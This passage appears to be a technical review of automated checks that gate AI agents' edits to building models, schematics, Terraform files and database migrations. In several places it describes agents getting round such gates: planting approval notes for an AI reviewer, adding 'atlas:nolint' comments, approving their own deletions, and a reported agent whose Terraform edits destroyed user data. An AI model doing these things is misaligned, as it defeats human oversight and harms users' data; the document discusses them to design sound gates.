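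IfcGym's dependency check uses only relationships recorded in the file and does not infer others from the geometry. Six of the 13 projects record neither which walls border a room nor which walls join. In those files, an agent can move a wall and pass the check as long as the wall's doors and windows move with it. KiCad's electrical check has the same weakness when a component library does not declare a pin's type. For building models, a fuller export would strengthen the check without new rules.

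### Training on the checkers' verdicts

Zhang and colleagues also used the checkers to train models to edit. They had Kimi K3 solve tasks on artificial buildings, kept 19,141 solutions that passed all four checks, and trained the two Qwen models to imitate them. They then had each model try a pool of tasks, about a third of them new, making eight attempts at each. They trained it to favour the attempts that passed all four checks over those that didn't. Strict success rose from 16.1% to 86.8% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 59.4% to 91.8% for the 27-billion-parameter one. On walls beside a room, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 100%.

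To find out whether all four checks were necessary, the researchers repeated the second stage of training for the smaller model, rewarding it only for passing the validity and intent checks. It scored 4.83 points lower than with the full reward (95% confidence interval 3.10 to 6.65). Some advantage for the full reward was to be expected, since the test used the same dependency and preservation checks that the full reward included. On outside benchmarks, the full reward gave a score 3.06 points higher on BIM-Edit but 3.25 points lower on BIBIMBAP, though the BIBIMBAP difference could be chance.

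The training and test tasks also came from the same templates, although the buildings were different. It is unknown how well the trained models would handle an unfamiliar type of edit.

In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed the trained 9-billion-parameter model the four verdicts after every step so that it could correct itself. Strict success rose by 0.40 points, which is within the margin of error. Feedback helped far more in Wynter's experiment with coding agents, but those agents received the location of each fault and the goal of the repair. An agent that receives only "dependency: fail" has to work out for itself which room it forgot. A gate that used the four verdicts would still keep failed edits out of the saved file, even if the agent couldn't repair them.

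### Whether the checkers agree with people and other tests

A building-model practitioner reviewed 30 edits by the trained 9-billion-parameter model, half of which had passed the checkers. The practitioner saw pictures of the building model before and after each edit, with the changes highlighted, but not the checkers' verdicts. The pictures weren't enough to judge nine of the edits, and the practitioner agreed with the checkers on 19 of the other 21.

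Both disagreements came from the specification. In one, the instruction was to put a door in "the wall on your right" along a route through the building. The specification named one wall, and the practitioner thought the phrase meant the opposite one. In the other, the agent moved a wall and also adjusted a basement room that touched it. The practitioner found this sensible, but the checkers rejected it. The file recorded no link between the room and the wall, so the specification didn't allow the room to change.

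One practitioner's review of 21 edits can't establish an error rate. In one of the nine undecided cases, an opening was 1.00 m wide instead of 1.20 m, and in another, a slab was 0.1 m too high or too low. The checkers caught both errors, but the practitioner couldn't see either in the pictures. Someone who approves an agent's edits from pictures alone would probably miss errors like these.

BIM-Edit, one of two public benchmarks that test the same skill with other scoring methods, has 324 instructions and compares each result with one target file. The best published score is 49.5 out of 100, from Gemini 3 Flash, and the trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 56.9. The trained model's lead is approximate because the official scoring program isn't public and Zhang and colleagues wrote their own. On two runs they held out to test it, their program came within 2.2 points of the official averages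 but was off by about 20 points on a typical task.

BIBIMBAP has 100 instructions, each with its own set of automatic tests. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best published result, at 50.2% overall. It scored 81.1% on creating elements but only 18.9% on deleting them. Across the models tested, the hardest requirement was keeping the rest of the building intact.

The trained 27-billion-parameter model passed 97.3% of the deletion tasks on IfcEditBench but scored only 30.0% on deletions in BIBIMBAP. Kimi K3, which hadn't trained on the IfcGym tasks, shows a similar gap, at 88.5% and 36.7%, so templates shared between the training tasks and IfcEditBench can't fully explain it. The benchmarks presumably differ in what they expect a deletion to leave behind. Some of BIBIMBAP's tests may also be too narrow. One instruction was to remove the wall that touches two others, but two walls fitted that description.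 Two models' results scored 0.5 and 0, although the practitioner considered both acceptable. A high pass rate on one set of specifications doesn't carry over to another set written by different people.

### Who would write the specification

A gate built from the four checkers would need a specification for every free-form instruction. In an office, the instruction comes first, so the specification would have to be written afterward. IfcGym didn't have this problem because a program picked each edit, wrote the specification from the building's data, and then produced the instruction.

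An engineer could write the specification by hand, but for a single wall move that might take longer than making the edit. Writing one makes more sense for edits that a firm repeats often or that are expensive to get wrong.

A language model could write the specification, as in ReliCAD. The system fills in missing dimensions and resolves ambiguous wording before it builds anything. If it guesses wrongly, the part and the specification will share the mistake, so comparing them will not reveal it. A person would have to confirm the guesses that matter.

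However, much of a specification doesn't depend on the wording of the request. Once the agent has identified which wall to move and how far, a program can read the doors, rooms and joined walls from the file, attach the standard rule to each, and forbid changes to everything else. The user then needs to confirm only the wall, the distance and the direction, perhaps by clicking on a highlighted picture. IfcGym's training tasks came from 284 templates of this sort, covering common operations on walls, slabs, columns, doors, windows and rooms. A firm could write a template once for each of its own routine edits.

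Templates can contain errors too. Before using a task, Zhang and colleagues ran a scripted correct solution, which had to pass all four checkers, and a deliberately wrong one, which had to fail. These tests would have exposed a specification like the one Lahiri describes, which accepted an empty list as the common elements of any two lists.

Open-ended requests are harder to check. If the instruction is to make a bracket stronger, an engineer who knows how the bracket will be used has to specify what load it must carry, from which direction, and how much weight it may gain. A simulation can then test the result.

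## Test results for circuit schematics

The standard automatic test for a circuit schematic, the electrical rule check (ERC), only looks at which kinds of pin share a wire. It doesn't compute what the circuit does, whereas a geometry kernel at least computes the whole shape of a part.

### How an electrical rule check works

Each pin in a component library has a type. An output pin drives a voltage, an input pin reads one, and a passive pin, such as either end of a resistor, does neither by itself. Other types cover power supplies and pins that can both read and drive. The program goes through the nets one at a time, takes every pair of pins on a net, and looks up their types in a table. For these three types, a typical table is:

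| | Input | Output | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Output** | Allowed | Error | Allowed |
| **Passive** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A few more rules apply to whole nets. For example, the program reports a net that has input pins but nothing to drive them.

Because the table uses only pin types, swapping the wires of two pins of the same type can't change the result. For example, a half-bridge is a pair of transistors in which the upper one connects a motor to the supply and the lower one connects it to ground. A driver chip has one output for each transistor. If the library labels both driver pins as outputs and both transistor gates as inputs, an agent can swap the two wires and each net will still join one output to one input. The schematic passes, but each transistor receives the other's signal.

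To catch this, a checker has to know which output belongs to which transistor, and that information is in the chip's datasheet. Datasheets, some of them over 100 pages long, also give:

- the voltages that each pin tolerates
- the parts that the chip needs around it, such as a capacitor across its supply pins
- the pins or resistors that set its address, mode or output voltage
- the pin numbers, which can differ between packages of the same chip
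- the order in which its supplies must switch on

Dumont and colleagues give the example of a microcontroller's reset pin. An electrical rules check (ERC) can confirm that the pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit specified in the datasheet.

### Turning datasheets into rules

*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses such facts. A language model writes a Python program that builds a KiCad schematic, the checker tests the result, and the model gets up to three chances to repair it. The checker has five layers of rules and replaces the usual pin types with 32 roles, such as "upper gate-driver output" and "regulator feedback".

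The team tested it on 62 tasks written by hand and 165 based on open-source boards. Every task was to design a new circuit, so the results may not apply exactly to editing existing ones. The last two columns show each layer's share of the failed designs, with all difficulty levels combined.

| Layer | Example of a fault | Hand-written tasks | Open-source tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical rules | An enable pin that nothing powers | 65% | 72% |
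| Power rules | A transistor's sensing pin joined to its main current path | 5% | under 1% |
| Pin roles | Swapped gate-driver outputs | 13% | 6% |
| Templates for types of part | A current sensor without its filter capacitor | 6% | 4% |
| Circuit patterns | An inductor on the wrong supply | 1% | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the program didn't run. The checker records only the first layer that fails, in the order shown, so the lower layers might have caught more faults than these shares suggest.

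In the first example, the model had put a voltage regulator's enable pin on a net called `EN_RAIL` but not connected a voltage source to it. The electrical layer starts at the power sources and follows the wires through resistors and inductors. It never reached the enable pin, so it reported that pin by name. The model then added a resistor between the pin and the input supply.

The role layer can catch the swapped gate-driver outputs because the role "upper gate-driver output" isn't compatible with the gate of a lower transistor. The electrical layer can't catch them, for the reason given above.

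The inductor was part of a step-down regulator, which lowers a voltage by rapidly switching the supply on and off and using the inductor to smooth the result. The inductor should connect the switching point to the output, but the model wired it from the supply to the output, which puts the full supply voltage on the output. An inductor's pins are typed as passive, so the pin types allow this connection. The pattern layer caught the error because it searched the schematic for a standard arrangement of parts and didn't find it. This layer has only five patterns, so it doesn't help with other kinds of circuit.

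When only the electrical layer was checked, 98.3% of designs for the easy tasks passed, compared with 88.1% when all the layers were checked. For the harder tasks, the figures were 84.9% and 72.4%. So among designs that passed the electrical checks, roughly one in ten for the easy tasks and one in seven for the harder tasks broke a rule in another layer.

Zou and colleagues had an engineer with over ten years' experience judge 300 designs, without seeing the checker's verdicts, to find out what the full checker misses. The engineer found faults in 10 of the 150 designs that the checker had accepted (6.7%, 95% confidence interval 3.7% to 11.8%) and judged 4 of the 150 rejected designs sound (2.7%). Three of those four false rejects came from the electrical rules. The engineer worked from the schematic and the code, so the results don't include faults that appear only on a finished board.

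The checker also doesn't cover heat, radio interference or what the circuit does when it runs. None of the rules that Zou and colleagues describe computes a regulator's output voltage, so the 52.3 kΩ resistor from the first section would pass.

The level of detail in the error messages made a large difference. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, passed in 81.3% of attempts when the messages identified the faulty pin, 60.4% when they gave only the category of error, and 57.7% when the model learned only that the design had failed. This fits the earlier result for building models, where pass/fail verdicts alone hardly helped.

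### Schematics that pass the rules but don't work

The format in which an agent writes schematics strongly affects how many faulty ones pass an ordinary rule check. In *SchGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce KiCad schematics in several formats. In one, the model connects pins by name, as in "connect VOUT on the regulator to the +1.8 V supply". In another, it draws each wire between two points on the page.

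Each version was tested on 500 requests. A schematic passed if its program ran and KiCad reported no critical errors. Experts then counted wrong or missing parts and wrong connections, and judged whether the circuit could do what the user asked for. The last column is calculated from the pass rate and the experts' judgements, assuming both cover all 500 requests. It is an upper limit because some of the rejected circuits might have worked.

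| Model and format | Passed | Part errors per schematic | Connection errors per schematic | Judged to work | Non-working circuits refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchGen, pin names | 96.0% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 82.6% | 23% |
| SchGen, drawn wires | 97.6% | 0.18 | 4.92 | 12.0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, pin names | 93.4% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 78.4% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, pin names | 64.8% | 0.08 | 0.82 | 55.0% | 78% |

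Both SchGen rows use the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The version that draws wires passed slightly more often, but only an eighth of its circuits worked. It usually chose the right parts, then connected about five pins wrongly per schematic. A wire that ends just beside a pin looks connected but isn't. This may not count as a critical error, since Luo and colleagues describe those as short circuits, conflicting nets and illegal connections. In the other format, the software looks up both pins before it draws a wire and stops if either doesn't exist. This check probably explains part of that format's slightly lower pass rate.

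The last column estimates *c*, the share of harmful edits that break a rule. The estimates range from 3% to 78% with the same KiCad rules, so a team can't reuse an estimate from someone else's agent, even for the same type of file. The figure for GPT-5.5 is high because the model made many mistakes that stopped its program or broke a rule, not because the checker was better.

Low error counts can also be misleading, because a single error can stop a circuit from working. SchGen averaged one connection error for every four schematics, but the experts judged that 17% of the circuits didn't work. They could also reject a circuit with no countable errors if it didn't do what the user wanted. In a consistency check, all six experts agreed on 478 of the 500 schematics.

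Looking up pins by name can also cause errors, because pins on the same part can share a name. In one protection circuit, a part had several pins called `K`, and the model connected four separate signals to `K`. Every name in the program was valid, but the software attached all four signals to the same pin and left three others unconnected.

### Language models as reviewers

Someone has to write each fixed rule in advance, and a board may use hundreds of different parts. A language model can read the datasheet of a part that has no rules yet, and can also compare the schematic with the user's request, so it can serve as a *semantic checker* that judges what the connections mean.

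*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The system first runs the design program and an electrical rule check. A second agent then reviews the circuit, using the request and summaries of the datasheets, for faults such as missing capacitors, swapped signal wires and parts that run on incompatible voltages. If it finds any, the first agent gets a list of them and tries again.

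The team ran four models five times on each of 20 tasks, for 400 runs in total. A human grader found that 115 of the resulting circuits (29%) didn't work. The rate was 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of the four, and 44% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the weakest. Many circuits had more than one kind of fault:

| Fault | Share of the 115 non-working circuits |
|---|---|
| Supporting part missing, unnecessary or of the wrong kind | 59% |
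| Wrong connection between parts of the system | 40% |
| Supporting part with the wrong value | 34% |
| Wrong local arrangement of parts | 27% |
| Wrong setting of a configurable part | 23% |

The errors include missing capacitors, swapped signal wires, and regulator feedback resistors with the wrong value. The reviewer was supposed to catch the first two. Circuits with more parts failed more often, with a correlation of 0.86 between the number of parts and the failure rate across the 20 tasks.

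The 29% isn't the reviewer's false accept rate, because some of the 115 runs may have ended when the system reached its limit on repair attempts, not when the reviewer approved the circuit. All 400 runs included the reviewer, so they don't show how much it helped.

In each run, the same model summarized the datasheets, designed the circuit and reviewed the result. If a summary leaves out a required capacitor, the model will probably omit it from the design and then miss the omission in review. A review by a different model that reads the datasheet itself would be more independent.

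A program that compared each circuit with a reference solution did much better than the reviewer could be expected to. It accepted none of the 115 non-working circuits and rejected 10 of the 285 working ones. But this method can't serve as a gate, because a team that already had the correct schematic wouldn't need the agent.

DRCY, the commercial review system that Dumont and colleagues describe, puts more work into the datasheets. One agent divides the schematic into groups, such as a regulator with its resistors and capacitors. Others find each part's datasheet, choose the relevant pages and extract the pin functions, voltage limits and recommended circuits. A critic scores each extract, and if the score is too low, the system tries another copy of the datasheet, up to five times. Several agents then review the same group separately, and a final agent combines their findings, giving more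 weight to faults that several reported and rechecking those that only one did.

Repeating the review helps if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each of three reviewers missed a fault 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But DRCY's reviewers share the same datasheet extract. If the extract omits the reset circuit, they may all miss the fault, however many there are.

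Dumont and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. They write that large companies use the system regularly, which suggests that engineers find it useful but doesn't show how many faults it misses. AllSpice, the company that makes the system, warns in its user guide, *DRCY AI design review*, that the system can miss problems and raise false alarms, and that it does not approve designs.

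### How much to rely on a model's verdict

Critics usually object to semantic checkers because a language model can be wrong and may give different answers about the same file. Fixed rules are sometimes wrong too. For example, 6.7% of the designs that Zou and colleagues' checker accepted were faulty. But a fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so an engineer can reproduce the mistake, correct the rule and test the correction. Changing a model's instructions might fix one missed fault but make the model miss another.

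A fixed rule is also harder for the agent to influence than a model is. A rule that reads only pins and nets ignores any text in the schematic, but a model might accept a note such as "reset circuit approved by the hardware team" even if the editing agent wrote it.

A fallible reviewer can still be useful. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 edits that pass the electrical rules, 10 of which are harmful. A reviewing model flags 7 of the 10 harmful edits and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 84 edits it doesn't flag, 3 are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 10% to under 4%. But 9 of its 16 warnings are false alarms. If the gate automatically refused all 16 edits, the agent would try to fix 9 that had nothing wrong with them, and might break some. If the gate held the flagged edits for an engineer instead, the engineer would have 16 edits to inspect rather than 100.

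It therefore makes sense to let a model's warning delay an edit, but not to let its approval override a fixed rule or replace a review the team would otherwise have done. An engineer should probably check any edit that could damage expensive equipment, even if the model gives no warning.

The model should also give evidence for each warning. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), a vendor-contributed article, argues that engineers must be able to trace every conclusion back to the schematic and the parts list. DRCY's comments link to the datasheet and highlight the relevant part of the schematic, so an engineer can dismiss a false alarm quickly. This evidence doesn't help with faults that the model fails to report.

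Zou and colleagues' system avoids much of the problem by using a language model only to set up the checks. The model reads each datasheet once and fills in the pin roles and a few standard rules, people correct the result, and fixed code does all the checking. In a sample of 482 pins, 93% of the roles the model assigned were right, and it found 89% of the correct roles. For the rules, the figures were 88% and 85%. After corrections, all four figures were 98% or 99%. Without the corrections, about one rule in seven would have been missing, and a missing rule never produces an error message. The work is worthwhile for parts that a company uses on many boards, since it needs to be done only once per part.

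### What simulation adds and what it needs

A circuit simulator calculates voltages and currents over time, so it can catch faults that no rule describes. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested six language models on 300 board designs, using both static rules and simulation. Experts wrote separate rules for each design to check its connections against what the design requires. The simulation then applies set inputs and tests whether the voltages and currents at chosen points stay within limits.

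On average, the models passed 71.8% of the static tests and 58.7% of the simulation tests. The gap was widest for internet-connected devices (75.3% and 45.0%) and almost disappeared for industrial circuits (83.1% and 81.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 77.7% of the static tests and 67.9% of the simulation tests, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct overall. For the other models, all weaker than current ones, the figure was between 4.4% and 6.6%.

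Qiu and colleagues don't report how many designs passed the static rules and then failed the simulation, and it can't be calculated from the averages. If 77.7% of Claude's designs had passed one test and 67.9% the other, at least 45% would have passed both. Only 8.15% were correct overall, so the averages probably count individual tests within each design. A model can therefore get most of the connections and voltages right on nearly every board and still produce very few boards that work.

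Checkers can also wrongly reject working circuits. Qiu and colleagues note that models often find connections that work in the simulation but differ from the ones the static rules specify. A checker with rules written for one solution would reject these circuits.

Before a simulator can serve as a gate, someone has to supply several things that a schematic doesn't contain:

1. **Component models.** The simulator needs a mathematical description of every part that affects the result. King and colleagues point out that microcontrollers, digital sensors and radio modules often have none.
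2. **Correct pin assignments.** A model may have terminals called "in" and "out", while the real chip has numbered pins. If the schematic assigns the numbers wrongly, the simulation can still succeed and the finished board will fail.
3. **Inputs and loads.** These include the supply voltage and how much current the rest of the board draws, preferably at their extremes as well as their normal values.
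4. **Limits.** Each voltage or current under test needs a permitted range, such as the 3.6 V ceiling for the regulator's output.
5. **A policy for failed simulations.** The gate needs to know what to do if the calculation doesn't finish or a part has no model.

In HWE-Bench, experts built a working reference circuit and a test script for each task. For a new board, that may take as long as designing the circuit. Testing is more practical for edits to an existing board, since a team can write the test once and rerun it after every change. The team also doesn't have to simulate the whole board. Replacing the microcontroller with a simple load that draws the same current would be enough to test the regulator and catch the wrong resistor.

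The test is valid only while the parts it describes are on the board. If an agent replaces the regulator with a different chip, the old model will still run and may still give 3.3 V. The gate should therefore first check that the parts list matches the list of models, and hold the edit for an engineer if it doesn't.

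## Test results for cloud configuration and database schemas

Someone has to supply a circuit simulator with component models and limits, but cloud tools get more of this information automatically. Terraform comes with a schema for each type of cloud resource, and it can compare an edited file with existing resources to work out what the edit would do.

### What information each Terraform check uses

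A Terraform configuration typically goes through three checks before it takes effect:

1. **Validation.** The command `terraform validate` compares the files with the schema of the *provider*, the plugin that connects Terraform to a cloud company. The Amazon plugin covers over 1,000 types of resource. Validation catches syntax errors and invented property names without looking at the cloud account.
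2. **Planning.** The command `terraform plan` is the dry run. It fills in the variables, reads any other files that the configuration uses, and lists the resulting changes. It fails if, for example, a variable has no value.
3. **Policy check.** A separate program, such as Open Policy Agent, tests the plan against rules that someone has written as code, a practice called *policy as code*. A rule might require encryption on every storage bucket or forbid the deletion of a database.

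A Terraform plan can succeed even when applying it would destroy data. Some settings can't be changed on an existing resource, so Terraform deletes the resource and creates a new one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an agent whose Terraform edits repeatedly replaced, or risked replacing, an application's store of user accounts, and the developer reported losing user data. The plan lists such deletions, so a policy rule can reject them, but planning alone does not.

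Checks that read only the files can also miss *configuration drift*, where live resources no longer match the files that define them. *RIVA* (2026) lists manual emergency fixes and automatic scaling as causes.

### Where Terraform files fail

In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) ran all three checks on 186 tasks, each asking for a new Amazon configuration. Each task had its own policy, based on what the request was supposed to produce, so the policy check served as an intent check. The table shows the first check that each file failed when the models had one attempt and no documentation. The last column is calculated from the others.

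| Model | Validation | Planning | Policy | Passed all | Failures stopped by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 | 40% |

Of the 158 files from GPT-5.4 that passed validation, 42 (27%) failed a later check. The last column estimates *c* for a gate that only runs validation. The estimate falls from 90% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest, which suggests models learn formats faster than they learn to meet requests.

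### Why failures move to later checks

In another test, Jouini let GPT-4o look up the provider's documentation and compared its single attempts with a version that allowed up to three retries after an error.

| Outcome | One attempt | Up to three retries |
|---|---|---|
| Failed validation | 27 | 8 |
| Failed planning | 19 | 7 |
| Failed policy | 9 | 14 |
| Passed all | 131 | 157 |

Policy failures rose even though the model did better overall. The checks run in sequence and stop at the first failure, so a file with both an invented property and a missing permission counts only as a validation failure. Once the model removes the invented property, the file reaches the policy check and fails there. Jouini calls this *failure promotion*. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the totals don't separate new faults from those that an earlier failure had hidden.

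Most of the files that passed validation and planning also passed the policy check. On net, 31 fewer files failed validation or planning, 26 more passed every check, and 5 more failed the policy check. The failure rate among files that reached the policy check rose only from 6.4% (9 of 140) to 8.2% (14 of 171). At the original rate, about 11 of the 171 would have failed, so the larger number of files explains about two of the five additional failures. The other three are too few to interpret.

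Retries tended to work quickly or not at all. GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts, while 16% used up every attempt. The error messages may be part of the reason, because they flag a disallowed property without giving the correct name, which is little help to a model that has never learned it. After retries, invented properties caused 27 of the smaller Qwen model's 69 failures.

### What changed when the model could read the policy

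Jouini then added the full text of each task's policy to GPT-4o's prompt. The share of tasks that passed all checks rose from 84.4% to 93.0%, and 11 of the 14 policy failures disappeared. Six tasks that had failed validation also passed.

The 11 tasks failed mostly because of naming rules that the requests never mentioned. For instance, a policy might require a bucket to have the label "example". These policies wrongly rejected files that otherwise did what the user asked. The other three failures came from defects in the benchmark. Two policies contradicted themselves, and one looked for a value in the wrong place. So none of the 14 policy failures is good evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood a request.

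The GPT-5.4 results therefore need a correction too. If the model failed all 14 of these tasks at the policy check, they account for half of its 28 policy failures. Another seven tasks failed at planning because they needed a file that the test environment didn't contain, which could account for half of its 14 planning failures. That would leave about 21 wrong files among the 158 valid ones, or 13% instead of 27%.

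The 93.0% success rate isn't realistic for everyday use, because each policy nearly gave the answer to its task. But a company's standing rules exist before any request, and an agent can read them from the start.

Errors in these benchmarks are common. Jouini's tasks come from an updated version of the IaC-Eval benchmark. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran the original version's reference solutions, and only 59% completed the planning stage. They corrected the benchmark, then gave a model structured information about the provider's resources. Overall success then rose from 27.1% to 62.6%, mainly because more files were technically valid, while the match with user intent levelled off.

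### Files that deploy but don't meet the request

In the IaCGen experiments of 2025, 42.7% of the templates with correct syntax failed when Zhang and colleagues deployed them to a test account.

Feedback fixed most of these failures. Claude 3.5 deployed 30.2% of templates on the first attempt and 95.5% within 15 attempts. When a cloud engineer also gave corrections, it reached 98% within 25 attempts. The engineer could see the reference template, so the 98% figure includes help that a real user couldn't give.

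The templates were much worse by other measures. On a sample of 51 tasks, an average of 58.8% of templates had all the required resources and 40.5% had all the required settings, but only 25.2% had both. On average, templates passed 75.3% of the individual security checks, but only 8.4% passed every check that applied to them. These two figures are compatible, since a template with a 75% chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine about 7.5% of the time.

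Some repairs also created new faults. When deployment failed because a parameter had no value, some models made one up, such as the name of a resource that didn't exist. The deployment then failed again, which exposed the mistake. But if the made-up name had belonged to another team's network, the template might have deployed and connected the new server to that network.

The tests covered so far all asked for new files. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) tests edits to existing projects, using 100 tasks in which ordinary program code generates the cloud configuration. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, always produced an edit that fitted into the project, but only 34% of its edits passed all the tests for the task. Current models are much stronger, so the gap between 100% and 34% is more informative than the 34% itself.

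A working system can still lack protections that its developers intended. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), Grynets, Fursov and colleagues had a model write the deployment files for three applications from their source code. All three applications ran, one after a small fix, but the model consistently left out the rules that separate the applications' internal networks. The source code didn't state that these rules were required, and testing whether an application responds can't show that they are missing.

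### What security scanners add

Security scanners are ready-made policy checks. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) used two of them, Checkov and Trivy, to test Terraform files from seven models. Each model wrote 510 files across 17 scenarios covering storage, encryption keys and private networks. A file passed Checkov if it broke none of the applicable rules, and passed Trivy if it had no problems of medium or higher severity.

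The table shows the three commercial models and the best of the four open ones. The scanner results are for prompts that listed the specific rules and the settings they required.

| Model | Passed validation | Valid files that passed planning | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
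| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0% | 0.8% |

Validation results are a poor guide to security. GPT-5.4 had the highest validation rate, but over 80% of its files failed both security scanners, Checkov and Trivy. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the commercial models' files in the comparison passed Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy.

However, failing Checkov doesn't mean that a file is dangerous. The most frequently broken rules require storage buckets to send event notifications and keep a copy in another region. A bucket for temporary test data may need neither. Such rules may also partly explain the 8.4% result from IaCGen, which also used Checkov. A gate that enforced every Checkov rule would reject nearly every file, so a team would have to choose the rules that fit its systems.

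Planning failures can be misleading too. In 346 of 413 cases, planning failed because a variable had no value. Many teams keep such values in a separate file, and some of these configurations would have passed with that file in place.

Listing the rules in more detail helped Claude and Gemini but sometimes hurt GPT-5.4. Its Trivy passes fell from 51 with general security advice to 24 with the detailed list. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to more elaborate designs, in which encryption keys and logs depended on each other in ways that Trivy couldn't resolve.

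GPT-5.4 did better when it could read the scanners' findings on its file and revise the file once. Its Trivy pass rate rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but its Checkov pass rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%. The two groups of files weren't identical, because only files with findings went through revision. Many Checkov rules are harder to satisfy in one revision because they require the model to add new resources, whereas Trivy's findings often name one resource and one setting.

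### Two migrations that leave the same schema

A *migration* is a script that changes a live database from one schema to the next. Unlike a new cloud template, it acts on existing data. Suppose a table of 10,000 customers has an optional column called `name`, the last in the table, and a user asks an agent to call it `full_name` instead. The agent could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN name TO full_name;
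```

It could also write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN full_name text;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN name;
```

Both scripts produce the same schema, but the second deletes every customer's name. The second script would be safe if the agent copied the names into the new column before dropping the old one. The table shows the results of different checks on each version.

| What the check reads | Rename | Add and drop | Add, copy and drop |
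|---|---|---|---|
| The new schema | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The old and new schemas | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The statements in the script | Warns that programs may break | Warns of data loss | Warns of data loss |
| The rows before and after | Pass | Fail | Pass |

A state check on the schema can't distinguish between the scripts. A transition check can do so only if it also compares the rows, because the old and new schemas are the same for every script. A check that reads the statements flags the harmful script, but it also flags the safe copy unless it detects that the copy preserves the data.

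An agent can cause this loss without writing any SQL. Prisma, a tool that lets programmers describe a database in a schema file, generates migrations from changes to that file. If someone renames a field in the file, the migration by default creates a new column and drops the old one, along with its data. Prisma's documentation therefore tells users to edit the migration before running it.

One way to compare the rows is to run the migration inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can undo together, and save the result only if no data has gone missing. This doesn't work on every database. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, dropped a table inside a transaction and then tried to undo it. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent because they save automatically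 before such a change. On MySQL and MariaDB, the gate would have to test the migration on a copy.

### Migration linters and compatibility checkers

A *migration linter* reads the statements in a migration and warns about risky ones. Atlas, a tool for managing database schemas, has over 50 such rules, which cover four main kinds of risk:

- **Destructive changes**, such as dropping a table or column.
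- **Data-dependent changes**, which succeed or fail depending on the rows. For example, Ent's *Verifying migration safety* shows a warning about making a column required, which may fail if some rows have no value for it.
- **Blocking changes**, which stop other programs from using a table while the database rebuilds it.
- **Backward-incompatible changes**, which break programs written for the old schema.

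According to Atlas' *Migration Analyzers*, the linter by default reports data-dependent changes but still finishes successfully, so a gate that checks only whether the linter succeeded would let them through. Problems with these changes are also easy to miss in testing. For example, a rule that no two customers may share a name can work on a small test database and fail on the real one.

The linter doesn't measure how long a change will take. Atlas' *Safe DDL on Large Warehouse Tables* notes that the linter checks for data loss and broken compatibility, not for how much data the database has to rewrite. The same statement may finish instantly on a thousand rows but take hours on a billion. Locking also depends on the database version. Squawk, a linter for PostgreSQL, warns that before version 11, adding a column with a default value rewrote the whole table while a lock blocked other use of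 it. Newer rules cover more of these cases; for example, Atlas now warns that changing a MySQL table's primary key rebuilds the table and its other indexes.

Even renaming a column can cause an outage. If an older version of the application is still running when `name` becomes `full_name`, its next request for `name` will fail. The safe method is to add the new column, copy the data, release a version of the application that uses only the new column, and drop the old column once no older version is running. Atlas describes the order of releases as "invisible in the SQL", so a linter can only warn about the drop, and someone has to confirm that the release has happened.

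A *compatibility checker* enforces this method by rejecting changes that could break existing programs. OctoFHIR's *Backward-compatible migrations* describes a gate that runs all its lint rules but fails only on such changes. It would reject the one-line rename. It would also reject dropping a column that no program has used for years, because it reads only the migration files and can't detect that the column is unused. But it would probably accept a migration that multiplies every price by 100 to change euros into cents. The column keeps its name and type, but any program that still reads the values as euros will charge 100 times too much.

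Atlas and Squawk both let people switch the rules off for individual statements by adding a comment, such as `atlas:nolint` in Atlas. An agent can write these comments too, so new ones need outside approval, as do comments that silence a type checker.

Some tools keep the approval for destructive changes outside the file. Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy* describes a setting that leaves drops out of generated migrations unless a database administrator turns them on. Prisma has a command for development databases that stops when it finds destructive changes. If a program runs the command without a person present, the command does not apply the update and lists what it would destroy. Prisma also has an option that accepts the listed deletions, so an agent that is allowed to use it can approve its own deletions.

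### Tests of agents on databases

Agents can't be relied on to enforce rules that the database doesn't declare. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested language models on six rules that the schema left out. When the prompt didn't state the rules either, the models' SQL didn't check any of them in any of the 60 trials. Some models added checks once the prompt stated the rules, but one locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Declaring the rules in the database would apply them to every program that writes to it.

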